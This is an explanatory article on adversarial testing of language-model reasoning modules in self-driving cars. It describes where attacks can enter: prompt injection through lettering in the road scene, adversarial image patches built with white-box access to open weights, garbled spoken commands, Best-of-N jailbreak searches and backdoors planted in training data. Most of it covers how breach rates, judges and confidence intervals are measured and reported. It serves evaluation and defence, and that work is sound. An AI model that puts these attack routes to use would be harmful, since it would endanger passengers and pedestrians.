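# Adversarial testing of language models that reason for self-driving cars

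## How language models reason inside a driving system, and where they can be attacked

An automated driving system turns readings from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder), into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers long split this work into stages. Perception software locates lanes and other road users, prediction software estimates where they will go, and a planner picks a path. End-to-end systems replace these stages with neural networks that learn jointly to map sensor input to the car's motion. Both designs have trouble with rare situations, which the field calls the long tail, because recorded driving contains few examples of each. Several developers have therefore added language models, whose training on text and images gives them general knowledge, such as what a stopped school bus implies.

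The reasoning module is the part of a driving system in which a language model interprets the road scene and proposes or explains a manoeuvre. Adversarial testing means giving that module instructions, signs, image changes or corruptions chosen to make it fail. A test case is a breach if it meets a failure condition that the tester set in advance. The breach rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of test cases that are breaches. This rate means little unless the reader knows what the model's output was connected to, because a wrong sentence on a screen and a wrong path in a moving car can each count as one breach.

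### Three roles, one street

Suppose a delivery van has stopped at the kerb just before a crosswalk. It blocks part of the lane and hides the near end of the crossing, and the self-driving car's route goes straight ahead.

A language model can simply answer questions about this street. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a tester can supply the picture and ask what the car should watch for. A good answer would mention the hidden end of the crosswalk, but the answer doesn't control the car. Two academic systems that recur in attack studies are mainly of this question-answering kind, and *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) describes both. Dolphins supports conversation about driving scenes. DriveLM connects questions about perception, prediction and planning, and can output the points of a future path as well as text.

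The model can also advise a planner. It outputs a recommendation, such as "yield", and separate software computes the path and may ignore the advice. Connecting the two takes additional engineering. To let models like DriveLM drive a simulated car, Zhang and colleagues added a second, general-purpose VLM that translates the first model's text into values for steering (−1 to 1), throttle (0 to 1) and brake (0 to 1). The second model either generates these values freely or picks from a list of candidate commands. Either model can make a mistake, so a crash alone doesn't show which one failed.

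In the third role, the model produces the path itself. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs an action, here a planned path, sometimes with written reasoning. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, LMDrive and SimLingo, which are research systems that drive and explain their driving in plain language. The paper's SimLingo set-up uses a camera as its sensor and runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator.

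### From camera image to planned path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-documented driving VLAs, and several attack studies use them. The company's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the steps such a model would take to handle the street with the van.

The inputs are images from several cameras over several moments, a record of the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text: a user's command or a navigation instruction such as "go straight". Software cuts all of this into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. One image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A VLM called Cosmos-Reason then extends the sequence, which has a fixed order:

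[camera images, own motion, reasoning trace, path]

The model generates each output from everything before it in the sequence. The reasoning trace is the text that explains the manoeuvre the model is about to make; NVIDIA calls it a chain of causation. In the training examples, each trace names at most one decision about speed, from a fixed list of seven, and at most one about sideways position, from a fixed list of eight. It includes only causes that bear on the decision and were visible before the decision was made. For the van, a trace composed from those lists might read, "Yield to the pedestrian entering the crosswalk, and nudge left within the lane for clearance from the parked van."

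The path comes next, as 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. Together they cover a little over six seconds of driving. The model predicts an acceleration *a* and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second. A simple motion model then changes the speed *v* by 0.1*a*, turns the heading by roughly 0.1κ*v*, and calculates the positions from those. This keeps the path physically drivable. It probably also means that a path altered by an attack will still look smooth, so a check on smoothness alone would not catch it.

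The path can contradict the trace even though it comes later in the sequence. It depends on the images and commands as well as the trace, so a model can write "yield" and then plan a path that does not yield. NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning (further training in which a score rewards better outputs) partly to make the path and trace match more closely, which suggests that training on examples did not make them match closely enough.

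Alpamayo 1, the public release of R1, has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Although the R1 paper describes reinforcement learning, *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which reports attacks on the public models, lists Alpamayo 1 as trained on examples only and Alpamayo 1.5 as the version that adds reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters and takes input from cameras on all sides of the car. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, it also outputs "meta-actions" such as yield or stop for a downstream planner, so one model can fill both the second and third roles.

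The smallest member, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the company designed it to run on a car's own computer, and it writes a trace only when the situation requires one. This saves computing time, but it also means that a safety monitor that relies on traces has nothing to check during routine driving.

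### What was on the road by late 2026

The manufacturers' documents do not show that customers' cars run any of these research models in the form that researchers attack. When it launched Alpamayo 1 in January, NVIDIA (2026) said the models serve as large "teachers" that developers distil into their own systems, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs. The R1 paper does report road tests, with a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output, but these were a developer's trials, not use in a finished product.

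Press coverage blurred this. *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars* (Kundu) named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo. A Japanese article, レスポンス's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026), gives a more detailed account of a press ride in March 2026 in a CLA with NVIDIA's software. The car offered what NVIDIA calls Level 2++. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises; at Level 4 it needs no driver within stated conditions, called its operational design domain. NVIDIA's staff told the reporters that an end-to-end model and a classical driving stack run in parallel, with rule-based and geometric safety processing beside the learned part. The classical software and the driver were therefore both possible checks on a bad plan. Given NVIDIA's statement about teachers, the learned part was more likely a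 smaller descendant of Alpamayo than the 10-billion-parameter model itself.

Edge is designed to run onboard, which brings it closer to use in cars than a laboratory model, but that does not mean it is already in service. Potter found in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (October 2026) that none of NVIDIA's European robotaxi, van and truck projects was running as a full commercial service on public roads.

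Waymo, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars, gives the clearest account of how a VLM is used in one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera data. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's path and signals for validating it. A further check for correctness and safety runs while the car is driving and can reject the result. The VLM's role is therefore close to the adviser's, since it is one contributor to the path. Waymo's slides for the machine-learning conference MLSys list text prompts among the inputs and "rationales" among the VLM's outputs, but they don't show that a passenger's words ever reach it.

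Waymo also has a better-known research model, EMMA, which takes camera images and a text command such as "turn left" and returns future waypoints, according to Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls EMMA a prototype that was not ready for commercial use. An attack that works on an EMMA-style model therefore does not by itself show that Waymo's fleet is vulnerable. Waymo also argues against relying on one network for everything. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate", meaning they output claims with no basis in their input.

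Many cars in China carry the label "VLA", but it is a poor guide to how their driving systems work. The carmaker XPENG (2026) says its second-generation VLA removes the "language translation" step and generates driving commands directly from images. By that description, the system writes no reasoning trace before it acts. XPENG began the rollout in March 2026, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports the full rollout of a newer version on 22 September.

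*小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级* (闫, 2026), an article based on company publicity, reports that language enters XPENG's cars one level up, through a "Master Agent" that interprets loosely worded speech and directs the driving functions. Passengers can ask the car to pull over or park nearby. In November, XPENG (2026) presented an architecture that makes this division explicit, with the VLA as the fast layer and vision-language task planning above it as the slow layer. *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that XPENG opened public tests of its city driving assistance in Europe the same month and plans its first deliveries outside China for the first half of 2027.

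Its competitor Li Auto states in a stock-exchange filing that its i8 and i6 cars come standard with its "VLA Driver large model". On 10 September 2026 it began sending a second version to cars already delivered, covering nearly one million users, and the same update added parking by voice command through smart glasses, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Both Chinese companies sell these features as assisted driving, so the driver is the last check. XPENG's robotaxi will not have that check, and by August it had permission for remotely supervised tests in Guangzhou with no safety operator in the driver's seat.

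### Where an adversary can reach the model

Each kind of input gives an adversary an opening, and the openings differ a great deal in what they demand.

| Input channel | How it could fail in the van scene | What an adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger speech or typed text | A passenger orders the car to keep going | A seat in the car, or control of the text after transcription |
| Navigation command | "Turn right" replaces "go straight" | Control of the navigation service or its link to the model |
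| Words in the scene | The model treats lettering on the van as an instruction | A printed sign and a place beside the road |
| Image content | A pattern on the van's door changes the planned path | A printed patch in view, or access to the camera feed |
| Sensor quality | Glare, blur or dirt hides the crosswalk | A light source aimed at the camera, or a hand on the lens |
| Training data | The model has learned to ignore crosswalks when a certain sticker is present | A way into the data, labels or model files before release |

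A passenger's instruction can be dangerous without being malicious. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. A system that accepts spoken orders has to refuse some of them, a requirement that doesn't arise in a car without such an interface.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues place their adversary further along the same channel, at the text that the model receives from speech recognition. This adversary can only change capitalisation, scramble words and add character-level noise. These restrictions fit a bad microphone or a strong accent better than sabotage, since anyone who controlled that text could write a different command altogether.

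Words in the scene can be used for prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the data it reads, such as words on a road sign, as an instruction. Developers cannot solve this by making the model ignore text, because a car that disregarded speed signs or the word "STOP" on the road surface would be dangerous. The CLA in the March demonstration used both to decide what to do. Scene text is also the easiest channel in the table to attack, because the adversary never has to touch the vehicle or its network.

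Image patterns usually take more preparation, and the attacker's knowledge of the model matters more. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the attacker has to try variants and observe the results. A white-box attack also uses the model's internal parameters, from which the attacker can calculate which pixel changes will affect the output most. NVIDIA has published the parameters of Alpamayo 1, so anyone with enough computing time can run a white-box attack on it. If a production model's parameters are private, an attacker must either use a black-box attack or develop the attack on a related open model and hope that it also works on the private one. Distillation makes the second approach worth taking seriously, because the small model in the car was trained on the outputs of a large model that may be public. Only testing the small model can show whether it has the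 same weakness.

Tampering with training data requires the earliest access of any attack and leaves the fewest visible signs. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a particular trigger appears. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling other developers' driving data. If a model used this way were corrupted, its labels could in principle pass the fault on to models that its owner never handled.

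### Attacks, accidents and hard scenes

An attack can cause the car to take a wrong path past the van, for example if someone put lettering there to mislead it. Accidental corruption can cause the same error, as when speech recognition garbles the passenger's order or rain blurs the lens. The error can also occur with clean inputs if the scene is difficult, with a child behind the van and worn paint on the crossing.

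The injury would be the same whether it resulted from rain, a bad transcription, a hard scene or an attack, but the likelihood differs. A fleet operator can measure how often rain and bad transcriptions occur, and the frequency of hard scenes depends on the roads. An adversary looks for an input that works and then repeats it. Once someone knows about a weakness, they can trigger it on demand, even if chance would expose it very rarely. Multiplying a breach rate by miles driven therefore does not give an accident rate.

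Whether a study resembles a deliberate attack or accidental noise depends on how the tester selects inputs. *ReasonBreak* uses the same kinds of garbled text in both ways. On recorded drives, Teymoorianfard and colleagues try up to N variants of a command and count a breach if any one of them succeeds. This method, known as Best-of-N, resembles what a patient attacker would do. In simulation, they apply one random corruption each time they call the model, which is closer to what a noisy microphone would produce.

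Those two settings also differ in whether the model's output affects its later inputs. In an open-loop test it has no effect, because the inputs are recorded. In a closed-loop test the output moves the car, in a simulator or on a real surface, so one error changes every image that follows. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated most driving VLMs only in open loop, partly because a model that gives advice in words cannot operate a vehicle unless something translates that advice into driving commands. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they miss both compounding errors and recoveries. If the model plans a path too close to the van, an open-loop test records the deviation and loads the next recorded frame, in which the car is back where the original driver steered it. In a closed-loop test the car is now half a metre nearer the van, and the model has to plan again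 from there.

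## How a breach rate is defined, calculated and compared

The basic formula fits on one line:

breach rate = test cases that end in a breach ÷ all test cases

If a tester runs 50 recorded drives with a corrupted command and 12 of them end in a breach, the breach rate is 24%. For that rate to be meaningful, the tester must first decide what counts as a breach, what to compare the output with, how many tries each case gets, and which cases to include in the denominator. Two laboratories that decide these differently can get very different rates from the same model, even if both calculate correctly.

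Most of the careful work on this problem comes from research on chatbots, which measures jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of jailbreak rates resemble a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Driving studies borrow these methods, so the objection applies to them too.

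### What counts as a breach

On the street with the stopped van, a tester could record a breach when the model fails to refuse a dangerous order, when it gives a wrong answer about the crosswalk, when its reasoning trace changes, when its planned path changes, or when the simulated car hits someone. A collision is closer to an injury than an altered trace is, but it isn't a stricter version of the same condition. A path need not follow its trace, so converting a rate of altered traces into a rate of collisions requires data on both.

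A simple condition for a breach can give a misleading rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attack methods on three small chat models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a breach, but 2.7% when a larger language model scored the answers for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The researchers read the answers selected from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. A reasoning module that responds to "keep going" with garbled text would cause the same problem, because it has neither refused the order nor agreed to it.

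### The reference and the denominator

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about road scenes and gets 20 wrong with clean inputs. Under attack it gets 60 wrong, including the original 20. If a tester counts every wrong answer, the breach rate is 60%, which describes how the model performs under attack. If the tester leaves out the 20 questions the model got wrong anyway, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the tester counts only the 40 new errors but still divides by all 100 questions, the rate is 40%, which describes what the attack added.

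A tester can also use the model's own clean output as the reference. This is often the only option for reasoning traces, because few datasets contain a correct trace for each scene. But the resulting breach rate measures change rather than error. A corrupted command that turns a bad trace into a good one counts as a breach, while one that leaves the trace equally bad does not.

The denominator can change within a single table. Teymoorianfard and colleagues calculate breach rates over all 195 recorded drives but report collision figures only for successful attacks. Among successful path attacks on Alpamayo 1, the collision rate rose by 5.81 percentage points. About a third of the attacks succeeded, so if the failed attacks did not change the collision rate, the rise over all drives was about 2 points.

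### How many tries each case gets

If the tries in a Best-of-N test are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, then

chance of at least one breach in N tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of breaching the model, the chance that 40 tries all fail is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one breach is about 87%. The model is no weaker on the fortieth try than on the first, so reports of "5%" and "87%" could describe the same model under the same attack.

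Some published comparisons mix success rates based on one try with rates based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had used 392 responses per request for its own method and one for the rival. Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32% when the rewriting method had up to 25 responses per request and the story method had one. When the researchers allowed each at most five, the story method won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

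The formula assumes that every case is equally easy to breach, which is rarely true. Suppose 100 scenes have an average breach chance of 5% per try. If every scene has a 5% chance, about 87 of them will end in a breach within 40 tries. If ten scenes have a 50% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 5%, but only about ten scenes will end in a breach. Readers therefore can't scale up a one-try rate from one paper to compare it with a 40-try rate from another.

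This is also why researchers disagree about how breach rates grow with the number of tries, N. Hughes and colleagues' *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the test that the driving researchers adopted, and reported that success seems to follow a power law in N. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and treats variation in success rates between prompts as central to the shape of the curve. The disagreement affects any extrapolation from a hundred tries to many thousands.

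The driving data seem to show the same unevenness. In the open-loop tests by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, path attacks on Alpamayo 1 succeeded on 33.6% of drives within 100 tries, and the successful searches needed 18.6 tries on average. If every drive had been equally easy to attack, that average would have been about 47. So the attacks probably worked quickly on some drives and hardly ever on many others.

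A tester who stores the outcome of every try can avoid the assumption altogether. For a case with *k* breaches among M stored tries, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact formula for the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one breach:

1 − C(M − *k*, N) ÷ C(M, N)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 5 breaches in 100 stored tries and N = 40, the result is 93%. This is slightly higher than the 87% from the earlier formula because the 40 tries are drawn from the stored 100 without repeats, whereas in the earlier formula each try has an independent 5% chance of a breach.

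The tries also have to differ from one another. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, asking it 40 times amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct responses for each case, dividing by N, and reporting the median. A median close to 1 means that, in a typical case, nearly every try produced a different response.

### ReasonBreak's definitions

To define breach rates for the Alpamayo models, Teymoorianfard and colleagues score the reasoning trace and the path separately. Their dataset contains no reference traces, so they compare each trace with the one the model generated for the clean command.

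A language model acts as judge and splits every trace into four fields. For "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", the object is the lead vehicle, the relation is the distance to it, the implication is a risk of collision, and the planning field is "slow down". The judge then scores how far the meaning has moved from that of the clean trace, from 0 (unchanged) to 1. This score is called semantic deviation, and a score above a threshold is a breach. Two other conditions do not depend on meaning. "Slowdown" means that the trace has become much longer, which delays the output, and missing reasoning (called "denial of service" in the paper) means that the model wrote no trace.

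For paths, they start from the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one. They then subtract the error that was already there without an attack:

excess error = error with corrupted command − error with clean command

If the clean path is on average 1.4 m from the recorded one and the corrupted path is 2.1 m from it, the excess is 0.7 m. This is below the study's open-loop threshold of 1 m, so it does not count as a breach. If the error on another drive rises from 0.3 m to 1.5 m, the excess is 1.2 m, which is a breach even though the corrupted path is closer to the recorded one than in the first case. Subtracting the clean error isolates the effect of the attack but does not measure danger. It can also miss a large change. If the clean path runs 1 m to the left of the recorded one and the corrupted path runs 1 m to the right,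 the excess is zero, although the two paths are 2 m apart.

| Target | Condition for a breach | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Object, relation, implication, planning, or the whole trace | Judge's score for change in meaning exceeds the threshold | 0.5 in the closed-loop sensitivity analysis |
| Slowdown | Trace grows by more than the threshold | Double the clean length in open loop; 25% extra in the closed-loop sensitivity analysis |
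| Missing reasoning | Model writes no trace | None needed |
| Path, open loop | Excess ADE exceeds the threshold on any of up to 100 tries | 1 m |
| Path, closed loop | Excess distance from the recorded position persists over a window of steps | 0.5 m, over at least four steps |

The paper's appendix states the open-loop path threshold in "min-ADE", which normally means the error of the best of several sampled paths. If it means that here, a breach requires the best path's error to increase by more than a metre.

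In closed loop, the researchers measure how far the simulated car is from its recorded position at each moment, and again subtract the distance for a clean run. The excess has to persist over a window of consecutive steps, because a single bad moment may be noise and an average over the whole drive would hide a serious late error. The researchers state this rule in two ways. Their formal definition requires the *average* excess over the window to exceed the threshold, while the caption to their sensitivity table requires *every* step to exceed it. Excesses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 m average 0.575 m, so they would count as a breach under the definition but not under the caption.

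The path rates depend less on the length of the window than on the distance threshold. With a 0.5 m threshold, they are 72% for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. With a 3 m threshold, they fall to 32% and 20%. Neither threshold is the correct one, since half a metre could be harmless on an empty road but far too much beside the van.

The paper reports two ranges for the rate of altered meaning in Alpamayo 1's closed-loop reasoning traces. The main text gives 48% to 62%, but the sensitivity table gives 78% to 90% at the default window of four steps. The paper does not explain the gap, which may come from different thresholds. Until this is resolved, it would be unwise to quote either range as the definitive rate.

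### What 50 clips can show

The closed-loop tests used 50 clips, so 72% is 36 breaches and 48% is 24. A confidence interval shows how far such a rate might move with a different sample of similar clips. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 36 out of 50 the interval runs from 58.3% to 82.5%, and for 24 out of 50 it runs from 34.8% to 61.5%.

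The intervals overlap slightly, but this does not mean that the test found no real difference between the models. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. More importantly, both models drove the same clips, some of which are hard for any model, and comparing the intervals ignores this by treating the two sets of results as unrelated.

McNemar's test compares the models clip by clip. It sets aside the clips on which both had a breach or neither did and looks only at those where they differed. If the models are equally vulnerable, each of these clips is like a coin toss. The totals tell us that Alpamayo 1 had 12 more breaches than Alpamayo 1.5, but they don't tell us on how many clips the models differed, and the result depends on that:

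| Breach in Alpamayo 1 only | Breach in Alpamayo 1.5 only | Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 clips | 0 clips | 0.05% |
| 19 clips | 7 clips | 3% |
| 26 clips | 14 clips | 8% |

The paper reports only totals, and all three rows fit them, so a reader can't check which is right. The middle row is roughly what we would expect if breaches in the two models were independent. Hard clips probably make breaches more likely in both models, so the true figures more likely fall between the first two rows, which would favour a real difference between the models.

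An interval calculated from 50 clips does not account for uncertainty about the threshold or the judge. It also assumes that the clips are independent, but ten clips from one drive down one road contain less information than ten from different cities.

A measured breach rate of zero should also be reported with an interval. If a test finds no breach in *n* independent trials, the highest underlying rate *r* compatible with that result at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 trials, *r* is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Teymoorianfard and colleagues saw no missing reasoning in their closed-loop tests on 50 clips, which is compatible with a rate of up to 5.8%.

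Independence is hard to achieve here as well, because testing 300 wordings on one scene reveals very little about other scenes. The bound also applies only to inputs selected the way the tester selected them, and an adversary who keeps trying selects them differently. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of a breach per independent try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one breach over 90 tries.

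### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real breaches and can flag outputs that are fine. If it catches a share *s* of the real breaches and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, then

observed rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, the true breach rate is 50% for both models and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's outputs correctly, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The observed rates differ because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real breaches in the first model and wrongly flags 16% of its other outputs, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

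If the tester knows *s* and *f*, the formula can run backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the second model this gives (60% − 30%) ÷ (90% − 30%), which is the correct 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction based on these two error rates. People label a sample of outputs that the judge has also scored, and the tester estimates the judge's error rates from the disagreements. The confidence interval has to be wider because the error rates are estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers have to justify using one set of error rates for several models, for the reason shown in the example above.

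Judges that do well on ordinary outputs can do badly on outputs produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four chat models, and found that the judges often performed close to chance. A separate judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people agreed with it in only 1,437 cases. The paper's text swaps the percentages, but it also reports that labels become rarer as the harm score rises, which fits the lower figure. Since nobody labelled the answers that the separate judge had passed, the study can show how often that judge wrongly flagged an answer but not how often it missed a harmful one.

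Best-of-N makes false alarms much worse, because a case counts as a breach if even one response is wrongly flagged. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time. Over 50 tries, it would report a breach in about 39.5% of cases even if no attack worked. Over the 100 tries that Teymoorianfard and colleagues allowed, the figure would be 63%.

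This matters for the paper's open-loop reasoning rates, which depend on a judge that the paper does not check against human labels. But a 1% error rate could not produce those results alone. At that rate, false alarms that appeared within the limit of 100 tries would take about 42 tries on average, whereas the successful attacks on meaning took between 7 and 11. Either the judge's error rate is much higher than 1%, or the attacks did change the traces. The second seems more likely to me than a total failure of the judge. The rates based on path errors and trace lengths don't have this problem because they don't use a judge.

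### Random decoding and simulator variation

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The same input can therefore produce different outputs. A temperature of zero should remove this randomness, but Hughes and colleagues note that rounding errors in the hardware's arithmetic still cause some variation.

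Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can raise the measured breach rate even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave a chat model 50 unaltered harmful requests. When the chat model answered each request once, their language-model judge found no breaches. When the chat model answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one breach for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%.

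Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request at each of 49 decoding settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely for those requests.

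An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with a control in which the model also runs 100 times on the clean input. Teymoorianfard and colleagues use the model's default output on the clean input as their reference and describe no such control. Some of their open-loop breaches could come from the model's ordinary variation, but the paper gives no way to estimate how many.

Two clean runs of the same clip can drift apart in a simulator because small differences compound in closed loop. Subtracting a clean run removes the drift that both runs share but leaves the random part of each. The window rule filters out brief spikes, but because it checks the whole drive for a bad stretch, it is more likely to find one by chance. A tester can measure this effect by running every clip twice with clean commands and scoring the second run as if it were an attack. If 10% of the clips breach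 in this test, a 15% rate under attack is weak evidence that the attack has an effect, while a 72% rate is still strong evidence.

### Attacks fitted to one model

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the model under test, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another model. Mixing the two biases a ranking. Suppose a tester designs a printed patch using model A, and it works on 70% of A's clips and 40% of B's. B would rank as safer, but a patch designed on B might have reversed the ranking, because each patch exploits quirks of the model it was designed on. To compare the models fairly, the tester can design a separate attack for each with the same search effort, or use a patch designed on a third model and claim only to measure transfer.

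The comparison between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 largely avoids this problem, because the open-loop search starts over for each model and the closed-loop corruptions are random. White-box attacks are much more prone to it. Test sets that keep only the scenes on which a particular model failed are too, because they give every other model an advantage.

The judge can introduce a similar bias. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the language model that scored the answers also paraphrased the requests for a persuasion-based attack. That attack had the highest average rate under this judge, 52.7%, but only 6.7% under a separate classifier. The researchers disclose the overlap, which may not have contributed to the gap, but an independent judge would have removed the doubt.

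### What a study has to report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need in order to check a jailbreak rate. Adapted to driving, and combined with the recommendations on judges and comparisons above, the minimum is roughly this:

- The exact failure condition, with its threshold, its units and the reference output or path.
- How the tester chose the test cases, which ones they excluded, and the denominator for every figure.
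- The model version, its decoding settings, what its output controls and, in closed loop, the simulator version and random seeds.
- What the attacker could see and change, the number of tries per case, the stopping rule, and the model on which the attack was developed.
- Results for clean inputs with the same number of tries.
- The judge's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels for each model and type of attack.
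- Breaches and cases as counts, with a confidence interval and a statement of which kinds of variation it covers.
- The outcome of every case, and preferably of every try.

The case-by-case outcomes are easy to publish and can make up for several other gaps. With the excess distance at each step of all 50 clips, for example, another researcher could compare the two Alpamayo models with McNemar's test, apply a 1 m threshold instead of 0.5 m, or find out which version of the window rule produced the 72%.

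## Tests that judge the model's answers

The easiest way to test a reasoning module is to ask it questions. A tester describes a driving situation in words, sometimes adds an image, and scores the reply. This requires no real or simulated driving, so one person with access to a model can run thousands of cases. These tests differ mainly in what they score: whether the model refuses, which manoeuvre it picks, how much risk it reports, or whether it describes the scene correctly.

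### Refusals by driving assistants

Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), in *DriveSafe*, listed 129 risks of in-car assistants built on language models and grouped them into technical, business, societal and ethical risks. For each risk they wrote one scenario and one request that a driver or passenger might make in it. They meant every request to be unsafe, so the correct response was always to decline, or to point the user to something safer without giving usable instructions.

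Two people labelled each response from six models, discussed their disagreements, and labelled the responses again. After the second round, their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they had already discussed their disagreements, this figure probably overstates how much two people would agree independently.

The refusal rates run from 0% to 86%. The paper does not give the number of requests behind each rate, but the percentages indicate the likely numbers. The technical rates are all multiples of 1/31 (19.35% is 6/31 and 58.06% is 18/31), so there were probably 31 technical requests. The business rates fit 12 requests, the societal rates 7, and the ethical rates 10. The one exception is Llama's ethical rate of 14.28%, which is the same as its societal rate and may be a copying error.

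Groups of 31, 12, 7 and 10 add up to 60 requests, fewer than half of the 129 that the paper describes. Larger groups would also fit, but only if the counts for all the models under a heading happened to be multiples of the same number. On the smaller and more likely group sizes, the models refused this many requests:

| Model | Technical (31) | Business (12) | Societal (7) | Ethical (10) | All (60) |
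|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Mistral Small | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 4 | 1 | unclear | 17 of 50 |

Each societal request changes a model's rate by 14 percentage points. DeepSeek-Chat's societal rate of 43% is three times Mistral Small's 14%, but the difference is only two requests, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 16% to 75% and from 3% to 51%. The totals are precise enough only to sort the models into rough groups. Claude and Gemma refused more than half of the requests, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Small refused about a fifth, and Llama fell in between. Another 60 requests could easily put Gemma ahead of Claude, or Mistral Small ahead of GPT-4o mini.

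Kumar and colleagues say they intended only to check that their requests were hard enough to expose failures, not to rank the models. The models are also old. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini all came out in 2024, and developers have used the names "DeepSeek-Chat" and "Mistral Small" for several versions. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do.

### Refusing a request and driving safely

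When an assistant declines to answer, a human driver is still controlling the car. If a reasoning module refuses an order while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the car keeps moving, so someone has to decide in advance whether it should then continue with the previous plan, slow down or stop. Any of these can be dangerous in the wrong place. Stopping on a railway crossing, for example, is more dangerous than most things a passenger could request.

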